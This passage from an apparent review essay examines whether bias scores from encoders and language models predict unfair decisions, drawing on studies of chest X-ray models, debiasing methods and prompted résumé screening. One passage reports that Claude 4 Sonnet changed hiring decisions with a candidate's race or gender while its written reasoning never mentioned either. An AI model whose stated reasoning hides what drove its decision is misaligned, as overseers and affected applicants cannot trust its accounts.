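Retrieval is also unusually close to what an association score measures. A CLIP-based search engine ranks photographs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the vector for the search text, and an association score averages the same kind of similarity over each group's photographs. If the score uses the same photographs and search terms as the application, it comes close to measuring the application's bias directly.

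An average association score may not match what users see in search results. Suppose women's photographs have an average similarity of 0.25 to "a friendly person" and men's have an average of 0.24. The score leans slightly towards women, but if the similarities vary much more among the men's photographs, men could still take most of the first ten places. The score is even less directly related to the decisions of a hiring system that trains a head on the same vectors, because the head can give weight to any pattern in them. For language models that make decisions from a prompt, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also reports an unreliable link between associations and decisions.

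## Does removing group information make decisions fairer?

Correlations across encoders can show that group information and unfair decisions tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. A more direct test is to remove the group information from a representation, retrain the head and measure the gap between groups. The gap should shrink if the encoder stores the group, the head uses it, and the decisions differ as a result, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

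### When a head uses group information

Suppose a linear head gives each person the score $w \cdot r$, and let $\delta$ be the men's average vector minus the women's. The difference between the sexes' average scores is then

$$w \cdot \delta = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the head's weights and $\delta$. If $\delta$ is long compared with the variation within each sex, a linear probe can predict sex well. But a head whose weights are at right angles to $\delta$ gives both sexes the same average score, however accurate the probe is.

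For example, let $s$ be 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, let $g$ be 1 for men and −1 for women, and suppose an encoder outputs the two numbers $s+g$ and $s-g$. A head that adds them gets $2s$ and diagnoses everyone correctly. A probe that subtracts the second from the first gets $2g$ and identifies everyone's sex. The head and the probe each need both numbers, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on sex.

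*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones et al., 2023) gives a similar example with colours and shapes. It concludes that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a protected attribute, and compares probing to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. The comparison slightly overstates the reliability of probes, since a weak probe can miss information that a stronger head would use.

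A classifier trained in the ordinary way tends to use group information if it helps predict the label in the training data and is easy to read from the representation. To test the effect of ease, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature of a 32-bit string. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both almost perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their vectors.

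The researchers then trained new classifiers on these vectors to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, and tested them on data where only one feature predicted it. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weak predictors, but favoured the easy one when both were strong. The experiment involved no protected attributes, but sex is probably an easy feature in photographs of faces, so a classifier might rely on it even when the vectors contain a less objectionable feature that predicts the label equally well.

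*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network. Networks sometimes relied on the more available feature even when another predicted the label better. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a misleading feature became more available as its correlation with the label increased.

### What chest X-rays reveal about race

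Medical imaging has become the main test case because its encoders store information that doctors can't see. *Reading Race* (2021) reported that neural networks can identify patients' race from chest X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. The researchers also retrained a network to predict race after it had been trained to recognise whether X-rays came from the same patient. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was between 0.83 and 0.90. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear probe with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, and found more information about patients' sex, age and race in the model's vectors than the radiologists could see.

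Some researchers think that group information encoded in medical models causes unfair diagnoses. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found this information in disease models for chest X-rays, eye scans and skin photographs, and argued that it leads to gaps between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposed checking each model for this effect by measuring whether fairness gets worse as the model encodes group information more strongly.

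#### Part of the gap came from the test set

Glocker and his co-authors looked for other explanations of the gaps. They trained networks on two public chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and set one threshold for all patients. Then they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease.

| Measure and dataset | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
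|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients labelled "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick patients labelled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Fluid around the lung detected, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Fluid around the lung detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling removed most of the gap in missed illness but none of the gap in detecting fluid. Training on one collection and testing on the other left the gap in missed illness unchanged. On MIMIC-CXR, the rates were 19% and 25% whichever collection the network was trained on. Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the gap came from who was in the test set. Whatever the reason, Black patients in the original test set were still more likely to have an illness missed.

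In another experiment, they did the reverse of debiasing by training a network to predict race and sex as well as disease, which encourages it to encode both attributes. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of fluid cases it detected rose from 84% to 86% for White patients and fell from 79% to 74% for Black patients. The gap grew from 5 points to 12, although the AUC for each group stayed the same. On CheXpert, the gap grew only from 6 points to 8, and the gap in missed illness shrank slightly. These figures come from single networks, but they suggest that encoding the group more strongly can sometimes affect fairness.

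#### Removing race from frozen encoders

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured use directly. Their data were 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients, and they tested six frozen encoders on ten diagnostic labels. For each of 24 patient attributes, they took these steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each coordinate of the vectors from the attribute.
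2. Subtract the predicted values, which removes the part of the vector that is linearly related to the attribute.
3. Train a new linear head on what remains.
4. Record how much the head's AUC falls.

| Attribute | AUC of a linear probe | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

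The heads barely used sex, which was the easiest attribute to read. They relied most on heart failure, which was harder to read but closely related to several of the diagnoses. Across all attributes and diagnoses, the strength of the association between attribute and diagnosis accounted for about half of the variation in how much AUC fell. The ranking of the attributes was almost the same for all six encoders. The attributes a head relied on therefore depended mainly on the diagnosis and the patients, which an auditor with only the encoder doesn't know.

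Kim and colleagues also found that removing race hardly changed the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation as well raised the gap to 0.079. They concluded that the gap doesn't come from a linear use of race.

This test had little chance of finding such a use. Step 2 subtracts the same vector from everyone in a racial group, so for a head with fixed weights it shifts all of the group's scores by the same amount. That can't change the order of patients within the group or the group's AUC. It can change who is above the threshold, as happened when Glocker and his co-authors encouraged their network to encode race. The gap in detected cases more than doubled while the AUCs stayed the same. Training a new head in step 3 can alter the order, but only indirectly.

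The fall in overall AUC, which was tiny for race, is better evidence because overall AUC compares patients across groups. But only linear information was removed. A small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining vectors with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex head might use information that a linear head can't. The AUC gap is also partly noise, since the difference between the highest and lowest of four estimates is always positive. Averaged over the diagnoses, the four groups' AUCs were between 0.752 and 0.767.

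### Debiasing that hides bias from the score

Work on language encoders ran into a different problem, which is that debiasing can change a score without removing the information. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, trace this finding to Gonen and Goldberg, who showed in 2019 that a popular way of debiasing word vectors had hidden the gender bias instead of removing it. Tokpo and his colleagues asked whether the same was true of newer encoders. They applied three methods to two encoders, BERT-large and ALBERT-large:

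- **Counterfactual augmentation** trains the encoder on extra text in which "he" and "she", and similar pairs, have swapped places.
- **Context-debias** retrains the encoder so that the vectors for words such as "nurse" are at right angles to those for gendered words.
- **Sent-debias** leaves the encoder alone and removes a gender direction from the vectors it produces.

The researchers scored BERT-large with a version of WEAT and with a test of how readily the model fills in "she" or "he" in sentences such as "_ is a doctor". With the debiasing method Context-debias, the WEAT score improved drastically, but bias got worse on the fill-in test. With Sent-debias, the results were reversed. An auditor could therefore have approved or rejected either method, depending on which score they used.

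They then trained a probe to classify words such as "she" and "king" by gender, and applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences with no gendered words. After Sent-debias, the probe assigned ALBERT's representations of these words to their stereotypical gender almost as accurately as before, but with much less confidence.

Lowering a probe's confidence does little to prevent a classifier head from using group information. Suppose a linear probe gives "nurse" a 90% probability of being female, and debiasing shrinks the relevant difference between vectors to a tenth of its original size. The same probe now gives about 55%, which looks nearly neutral, but it still classifies the word as female. A head can undo the shrinkage by making the corresponding weights ten times larger. Training may discourage such large weights, but it doesn't rule them out.

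#### Effects on later decisions

Tokpo and his colleagues trained the original and debiased encoders to predict occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments. None of the three debiasing methods consistently reduced the true-positive-rate gap. The gap did fall when they deleted gendered words and names from the task data, or added copies with the genders swapped. The gaps were smallest when they swapped genders in both the encoder's training text and the task data.

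Sent-debias did improve one result, making predictions change less when the researchers swapped the gendered words in a biography. It removes gender information from the vector for the whole text, which the classification head takes as input. The other two methods change the encoder, so later training can bring that information back.

Steed, Panda and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that bias in RoBERTa contributed little to the model's bias after training on a task, and that the task's data explained more. Tokpo and colleagues agree with this conclusion but criticise part of the evidence. Steed and colleagues measured the effect of Sent-debias with the fill-in test, which depends on the encoder's internal layers. Sent-debias doesn't change those layers, so the test can't properly show whether it worked.

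### Eight methods on the same two tasks

*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that remove group information from the representation with methods that correct the decisions. One task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with the author's dialect (African American or Standard American English) as the protected attribute. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad. The test data had equal numbers of each combination of dialect and sentiment. The other task was to predict occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with gender as the protected attribute.

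After training, the researchers measured how accurately a neural network (the "attacker") could predict the attribute from the last layer. The gaps below are true-positive-rate gaps in percentage points, averaged over the labels with more weight on large gaps.

| Method | What it changes | Tweets: attacker accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: attacker accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
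| Ordinary training | Nothing | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | Representation | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | Representation | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Contrastive, all people | Representation | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, within each label | Representation | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |
| FairBatch | Sampling of training data | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
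| EO-GLB | Weights on training data | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Gate | Gives the model the attribute | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |

The Gate row shows that a representation can contain all the group information and still lead to small gaps. Gate adds the protected attribute to the representation and balances the training data, so the model can correct for the group instead of using it as a clue. On biographies, the contrastive method, which mixes the groups' vectors, lowered the attacker's accuracy by more than 20 points, but the gap was slightly larger than with ordinary training.

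Removing group information clearly helped with the tweets, where every method in the table reduced the gap by more than 20 points. Dialect strongly predicted the label in the training data, but relying on it caused errors on the test data, so methods that reduced the gap also improved accuracy. But the reduction in the gap didn't match the drop in the attacker's accuracy. INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the direction it uses, reduced the gap by 24.4 points and the attacker's accuracy by only 1.2. This is probably because INLP removed the linear information that the final layer could use and left non-linear information that only the attacker could use.

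Shen and colleagues report that the correlation between the fairness of the representation and the fairness of the decisions is 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. To calculate this, they sorted the methods into five groups, fitted a distribution to the results and drew 20,000 random samples from each group. These samples add no information, so the correlations still rest on a handful of methods and could easily have missed a real relationship. The individual rows of the table are stronger evidence, and they are enough to show that neither kind of fairness implies the other.

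### Fair decisions from representations that still reveal the group

A company that wants to share its vectors needs more than fair decisions from one head, because other users will train their own. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested whether methods designed for this purpose remove the protected attribute. They trained eight methods on six datasets, with eleven settings for the weight given to fairness. Then they used automated machine learning, software that tries many types of classifier and keeps the best, to predict the attribute from each representation. In total they trained about 225,000 models and made 110,000 attempts to recover the attribute.

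Four of the methods either add randomness or restrict each coordinate to a few values. With enough weight on fairness, the software could predict the protected attribute from their output only about as well as guessing. The other four produce ordinary vectors without randomness, and the software could still recover the attribute at many or all settings. One of these, an adversarial method, made fair decisions on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants will reoffend, even though the software could recover the attribute from its vectors.

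The researchers suggest that some fair decisions came from classifier heads that predicted badly. When base rates differ between groups, an inaccurate head can have a smaller demographic parity gap than an accurate one. A method can therefore appear to remove group information when it has only made the head less accurate.

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain their results. According to the theorem, a network is reversible, and so keeps all the group information, if it has no randomness and each layer applies a reversible function such as the sigmoid. This is too strong as stated, because each layer also multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a weight of zero can delete a coordinate. The argument holds for typical weights, which rarely map two people in a finite dataset to exactly the same point. The experiments are more informative than the theorem because they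 show that existing software could extract the information.

### Two studies in which gaps shrank

#### Adding noise to a branch that encodes sex

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) starts with a frozen image encoder and adds two small trainable branches, one to learn the task and one to learn the protected attribute. The method adds random noise to the attribute branch's output, joins it to the task branch's output and passes the result to the prediction head. Training also includes a fairness loss that directly penalises the demographic parity gap in the head's predictions.

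The researchers tested the parts of the method on celebrity photographs. In one task the label was smiling and the protected attribute was sex, and in the other the label was having a big nose and the attribute was age. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Training | Smiling: accuracy | Smiling: parity gap | Big nose: accuracy | Big nose: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task branch only | 89.6% | 16.4 | 81.2% | 30.8 |
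| Task branch and fairness loss | 91.4% | 11.1 | 80.7% | 22.2 |
| Both branches, kept separate, and fairness loss | 92.5% | 12.3 | 83.2% | 27.2 |
| The same with noise (FairNVT) | 93.1% | 9.1 | 83.4% | 22.9 |

The last two rows differ only in the noise, and adding it reduced the gap by 3.2 and 4.3 points. This is evidence that hiding group information from a head can make its decisions fairer. However, the noise hides information that the method had added through the attribute branch. Compared with the simpler model in the second row, FairNVT had a smaller gap for smiling and a slightly larger one for big noses, though it was more accurate on both. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the fairness loss, which acts on decisions.

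Tang and colleagues report that an attacker could predict sex from the vector given to the head with only 52.1% accuracy. The true leakage must be higher, because that vector includes the whole output of the task branch, from which another attacker predicted sex with 68.3% accuracy. Even guessing sex from whether the head predicted a smile would work better than the first attacker, since the parity gap of 9.1 points gives a balanced accuracy of about 54.6%, compared with the attacker's 51.7%. Auditors can apply this check to any representation, since an attacker that does worse than the head's decisions has missed group information that the representation contains.

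The noise also offers little protection if someone can obtain the vector for the same photograph repeatedly. Averaging 50 noisy copies of the vector raised the attacker's accuracy to 92.5%.

#### Unlearning a stereotype before predicting income

Arzaghi and colleagues debiased three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using questions about money such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. Their method lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, raises the probability of the other answer and penalises any difference between the two. It also keeps the model close to the original on unrelated questions. In Llama-3.1, the difference in probability between the two answers fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

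They then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from records written out as sentences, both by training a logistic regression on the frozen model's vectors and by training the language model itself. Across both set-ups, the demographic parity gap between women and men shrank in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the median reduction was only 0.7 percentage points. The largest changes, one improvement and one deterioration of 6.8 points each, were both on the German Credit dataset, which is the smallest and therefore the noisiest.

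This debiasing removed a stereotype but did not try to remove group information. The income records given to the model even included each person's sex, in phrases such as "sex is Male". The small improvements therefore support the idea that a model's associations can influence its later decisions, but they provide little evidence about whether hiding a person's group would have helped.

### Why the results differ

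The training data explain much of the disagreement. In the tweets, dialect strongly predicted the label, so the head learned to use it during ordinary training, which left a large gap for interventions to remove. In the chest X-rays, sex only weakly predicted the label, so removing it changed almost nothing, even though sex was easier to predict than any other attribute.

The results also depend on which gap a study measures. Limiting group information guarantees a limit on only the demographic parity gap. Tang and colleagues used a fairness loss that targets this gap, although their true-positive-rate gaps shrank too. Several of the less encouraging studies measured true-positive rates or AUC, which can differ between groups even if the representation contains no group information, as in the earlier example of a misjudged minority. A representation may contain better evidence about one group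 than another, and removing group information doesn't improve that evidence.

Methods that act on the head's output are more directly connected to fairness. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* that one measure of dependence between predictions and the protected attribute is proportional to a weighted sum of demographic parity gaps, so reducing the measure also reduces that sum. Their training method approximates this measure with the hidden layers of two networks, one that predicts the label and one that predicts the attribute. It discourages the label network from sharing information with the attribute network, but doesn't require removing group information from the underlying encoder.

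Debiasing the encoder may also be more effective when group membership no longer helps the classifier predict the labels in the task data. On the employment records, unlearning the stereotype reduced the demographic parity gap of a logistic regression on Llama's vectors from 8.4 to 7.1 points. Adding copies of the training records with the sexes swapped reduced it to 8.0. Doing both reduced it to 1.4, with slightly higher accuracy, and the pattern was the same for the other two language models. On the income records, however, doing both reduced the gap for Llama only from 30.2 to 28.8 points.

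## What changes when a language model is used by prompting?

In most of the experiments so far, someone trained a head on an encoder's vectors. A company that prompts a language model skips this step and collects no labels. The recruiting firm can tell the model to act as a hiring manager, add an applicant's résumé and ask for a yes or no. The firm contributes only this prompt, which it can rewrite at any time. The same model, with the same weights, can also sort the newspaper's comments and the insurer's claims.

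Screening applicants by prompting a language model is still a downstream task, and an auditor can still compute a demographic parity gap from the model's answers. It is less clear what it means to measure the model apart from any task.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) traces how the meaning of "intrinsic" changed. For word vectors, an intrinsic measure used only the vectors. With language models, researchers extended the term to scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to words. Some later called any test run before fine-tuning intrinsic, even a question-answering test.

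One example shows how little now separates intrinsic from extrinsic measures. A test gives the model the words "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities of male and female next words. An auditor could instead let the model continue the phrase thousands of times and count the male and female words. Both methods approach the same number, but the first looks like an intrinsic measure and the second like an extrinsic one.

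For an auditor, the more useful distinction is between activations, the vectors a model computes at each layer, and elicited associations, its answers to prompts that ask it to link groups with concepts. Abramski and colleagues point out that the studies that found weak links between intrinsic and extrinsic bias used only measures that need access to the model's internals. Elicited associations might therefore predict decisions better.

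However, an association elicited by prompting is itself behaviour, and it depends on how the auditor asks. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test for 24 models and notes that, because the adapted test doesn't record reaction times, its scores measure explicit associations between words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some of these biases shrink when a model reasons before it answers.

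In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at an AI security company gave seven models seven kinds of test about the same groups. GPT-5.4-mini gave the stereotypical answer in every decision task it didn't refuse, but in only 57% of sentence completions. These two results show that one test format can't substitute for another. They also suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion, which is that models avoid stereotypes when a test is obvious and reproduce them when it is subtle.

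### Surnames and status in Chile

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, published in August 2026, compared elicited associations with decisions in eight models. It used 10 Chilean surnames typical of the elite, 10 common ones and 10 rare ones. The rare names were a check on whether models reacted to status or only to unusual names.

Each model received 1,032 prompts. In the association test, it had to distribute 100 points among levels of university prestige, and then among types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. The decision test used 192 invented profiles of people seeking university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. The model scored each profile three times: once with an elite surname, once with a common surname and once with no name.

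The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames. Association is in points given to high-status outcomes, and the decision effect is in standard deviations.

| Model | Association | Decision effect | Equivalent to no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
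| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

Elite surnames received significantly more high-status points than common ones in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano, and more than rare ones in all eight models. The effects on decisions were close to zero. An effect counted as equivalent to zero if the data ruled out a difference larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, a limit the researcher set in advance. The two GPT models failed this test because their results were too imprecise, and Llama 4 Maverick showed a small advantage for elite names.

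Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.59 to 0.79. The estimate also depends on the scale, since it uses raw score differences and the standardised effects in the table give about −0.19. Either way, the decision effects vary too little for any score to predict them well. The table's top rows are better evidence, because they show very strong associations in models whose decisions barely changed.

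The decision task left little room for a surname to matter, though. Every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main prompts told the model how much weight to give each one. Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the correct ones, so it was nearly following a formula. When the prompts omitted the weights, the researcher found no significant advantage for elite names after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the profiles still contained all four kinds of evidence. A model choosing between two résumés with little information might rely more on a name.

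The researcher elicited the associations in this study by prompting and did not examine the models' activations. When the researcher let models reply that a surname wasn't enough to go on, four always did, including GPT-5.4 Mini, which had shown a 40.8-point difference when it had to answer. The researcher had planned to repeat the runs and try English prompts, but skipped both because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75.

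### Decisions built to match the association

An earlier study found a closer link. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, asked eight models to assign words to one of two names or groups. If a model gives Julia 3 wedding words and 4 office words, and Ben 1 wedding word and 6 office words, its score is

$$\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{6}{7} - 1 = 0.29$$

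The score is 1 if every assignment fits the stereotype and 0 if the names make no difference. GPT-4 did well on existing tests, answering "not enough info" to 98% of ambiguous questions in BBQ. But in one example it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". On average, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

In the decision test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each a role. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. Bai and colleagues report that elicited associations predicted such decisions better than embedding-based scores did.

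The researchers designed each decision to match an association, and some of the decisions are little more than the association test set in a story. In one, a Black child and a White child enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which of them should draw "painful" and which "joyful". A strong link between the test and the decision is unsurprising there. The researchers also made each decision a comparison between two people, because psychologists had found that implicit bias shows more clearly in comparisons than in separate judgements. In the surname study, by contrast, models scored one profile at a time.

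### The same measure before and after prompting

Earlier studies usually compared two different measures, which made weak correlations hard to interpret. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, avoided this problem by using one measure throughout. They gave models the WinoBias sentences, in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two workers. An occupation's selection bias is the rate at which the model picks it when the pronoun is "he", minus the rate when the pronoun is "she". If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of sentences with "he" and 30% with "she", the selection bias for carpenters is 50 percentage points.

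The researchers first compared the probabilities of the two occupations as the next words, which they call intrinsic bias. Then they asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, with and without worked examples in the prompt. For each of four models, the correlation across 40 occupations was at least 0.94. It was at least 0.97 when the model reasoned step by step. On a short version of BBQ, the lowest correlations were:

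| Attribute | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

The shared measure makes these results easy to interpret, but it also makes high correlations likely. Both measurements use the same sentences and the same choice between two occupations, and both come from the model's output. The study therefore shows that a model's stereotypes persist when the format changes, but not that a score from activations predicts decisions about applicants.

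The amount of bias can also change even when the correlation is high. Llama 3 70B's average selection bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points with a plain prompt, even though the correlation was 0.94. An auditor who measured only the original model would have known which occupations it stereotyped, but would have expected more than twice as much bias as the prompted model showed.

Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model, while the surname study compared models with each other. A firm choosing between models needs the second comparison. For prompts with worked examples, the published averages give a correlation of 0.85 across the four models, but with so few models, any correlation below 0.95 could easily be due to chance. The results for plain prompts can't resolve this, because the paper's figures for Mistral are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in every column, probably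 through a copying mistake.

The prompt can reverse a bias. When the researchers began it with false generalisations that contradicted the stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men, the correlation became −0.62 for Llama 3 8B and −0.80 for Llama 3 70B, but stayed at 0.87 for Falcon 40B. An auditor who tests a model without the firm's own prompt could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

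### Scores from activations

Someone with access to a model's internals can still look for bias there. BiasLens, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, adapts the idea of an association score to language models. To compare how closely "doctor" is related to "male" and "female", it works as follows:

1. Another language model writes 150 sentences about doctors. At every layer, a linear classifier learns to tell their activations from those of random web text, and its weights give a direction for "doctor".
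2. The program runs the model on a neutral sentence and pushes the activations along that direction until the classifier is 99.9% sure that the text is about doctors.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features that are mostly zero, converts the final layer's activations before and after the push. The difference between the two lists is the concept's vector $c$.
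4. After repeating this for "male" and "female", the program computes the score:

$$\left| \cos(c_{\text{doctor}}, c_{\text{male}}) - \cos(c_{\text{doctor}}, c_{\text{female}}) \right|$$

BiasLens doesn't require anyone to collect or label test cases, so an auditor can try combinations of concepts and groups for which no test exists. In Gemma 2 2B, the concept "surgery" scored 0.113 for public versus private insurance and 0.030 for White versus Black. Like SAME, BiasLens doesn't show which group is closer to the concept.

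To validate BiasLens, the researchers used three small open models to classify restaurant and film reviews as positive or negative. They compared reviews that mentioned a topic, such as food or service, with reviews that didn't, and measured the gap in performance. Then they checked whether topics with higher BiasLens scores had larger gaps. These are the rank correlations:

| Gap between reviews | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
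|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| True-positive rate | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Sensitivity to changed wording | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Distribution of predictions | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The paper's summary gives a correlation above 0.85, which fits the first row for the two Gemma models. But each figure comes from only six topics, so a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. For Llama, topics with higher scores had smaller true-positive-rate gaps. The groups were kinds of review, not people, so the test is weak evidence about whether BiasLens would predict unfair hiring.

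*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether fine-tuning has made a model more biased. Fine-tuning distorts the space of activations, so the method describes each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed neutral sentences. It then measures whether sentences about a group have moved closer to positive or negative statements than they were in the original model. The method takes about three minutes to run.

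Researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on harmless data and on harmful data, and blended the two results in different proportions. The shift in activations correlated significantly with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.84, while one for Gemma was only 0.04. The shift in activations was therefore a useful warning sign in most cases, although deliberately harmful training data probably made the changes easier to detect than ordinary fine-tuning would. The researchers recommend using the method alongside tests of a model's outputs.

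### Realistic prompts

Testing a model's outputs can also give misleading results if the test doesn't resemble the way people use the model. Lum and colleagues call many standard benchmarks "trick tests" because the benchmarks use contrived snippets to provoke a biased answer. They compared three such tests with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of typical product users, and exercises for English learners. In each realistic task, the model wrote about people in 40 occupations, and the researchers counted how often the person was male or female.

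Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on all three trick tests, but in only two of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks. A model picked at random would average three. Results were similar for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM. The realistic tasks also disagreed with each other, so a good result for bedtime stories did not predict a good result for language exercises. Seven models from two families, all now old, are a small sample, but an auditor can't assume that a task is a good substitute for another just because it is realistic.

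#### Fourteen models read the same résumés

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans, and the model saw one application at a time and answered yes or no. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted applications with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

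A small average gap can hide many decisions that changed with the applicant's name. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two applications in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a demographic parity gap of 3 points.

These results seem to contradict those of Bai and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 steered Black candidates towards lower-status jobs. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that audits of such decisions have produced contradictory results even for the same models. It suggests that the choice of task, or whether the model sees one candidate or several, could explain the difference.

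#### Adding the company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that measured bias can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. They found almost no bias in a simple résumé test with an instruction not to discriminate. Then they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11.

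The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor could hardly have predicted this from the simple test. The prompts in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* named the company but didn't describe its culture, so GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no gap there, might show one when a firm uses a longer prompt.

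Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably reveal its bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such unmentioned influences in hiring, lending and university admissions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers of five open models was mostly below 0.6.

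#### Editing activations

Karvonen and Marks then tested whether the decisions depended on activations that encode race and gender. For each layer of four open models, they took the difference between the average activations for two groups, rescaled it and set its length to 1, which gave a direction $u$. They also calculated $b$, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they changed every activation $v$ to

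$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

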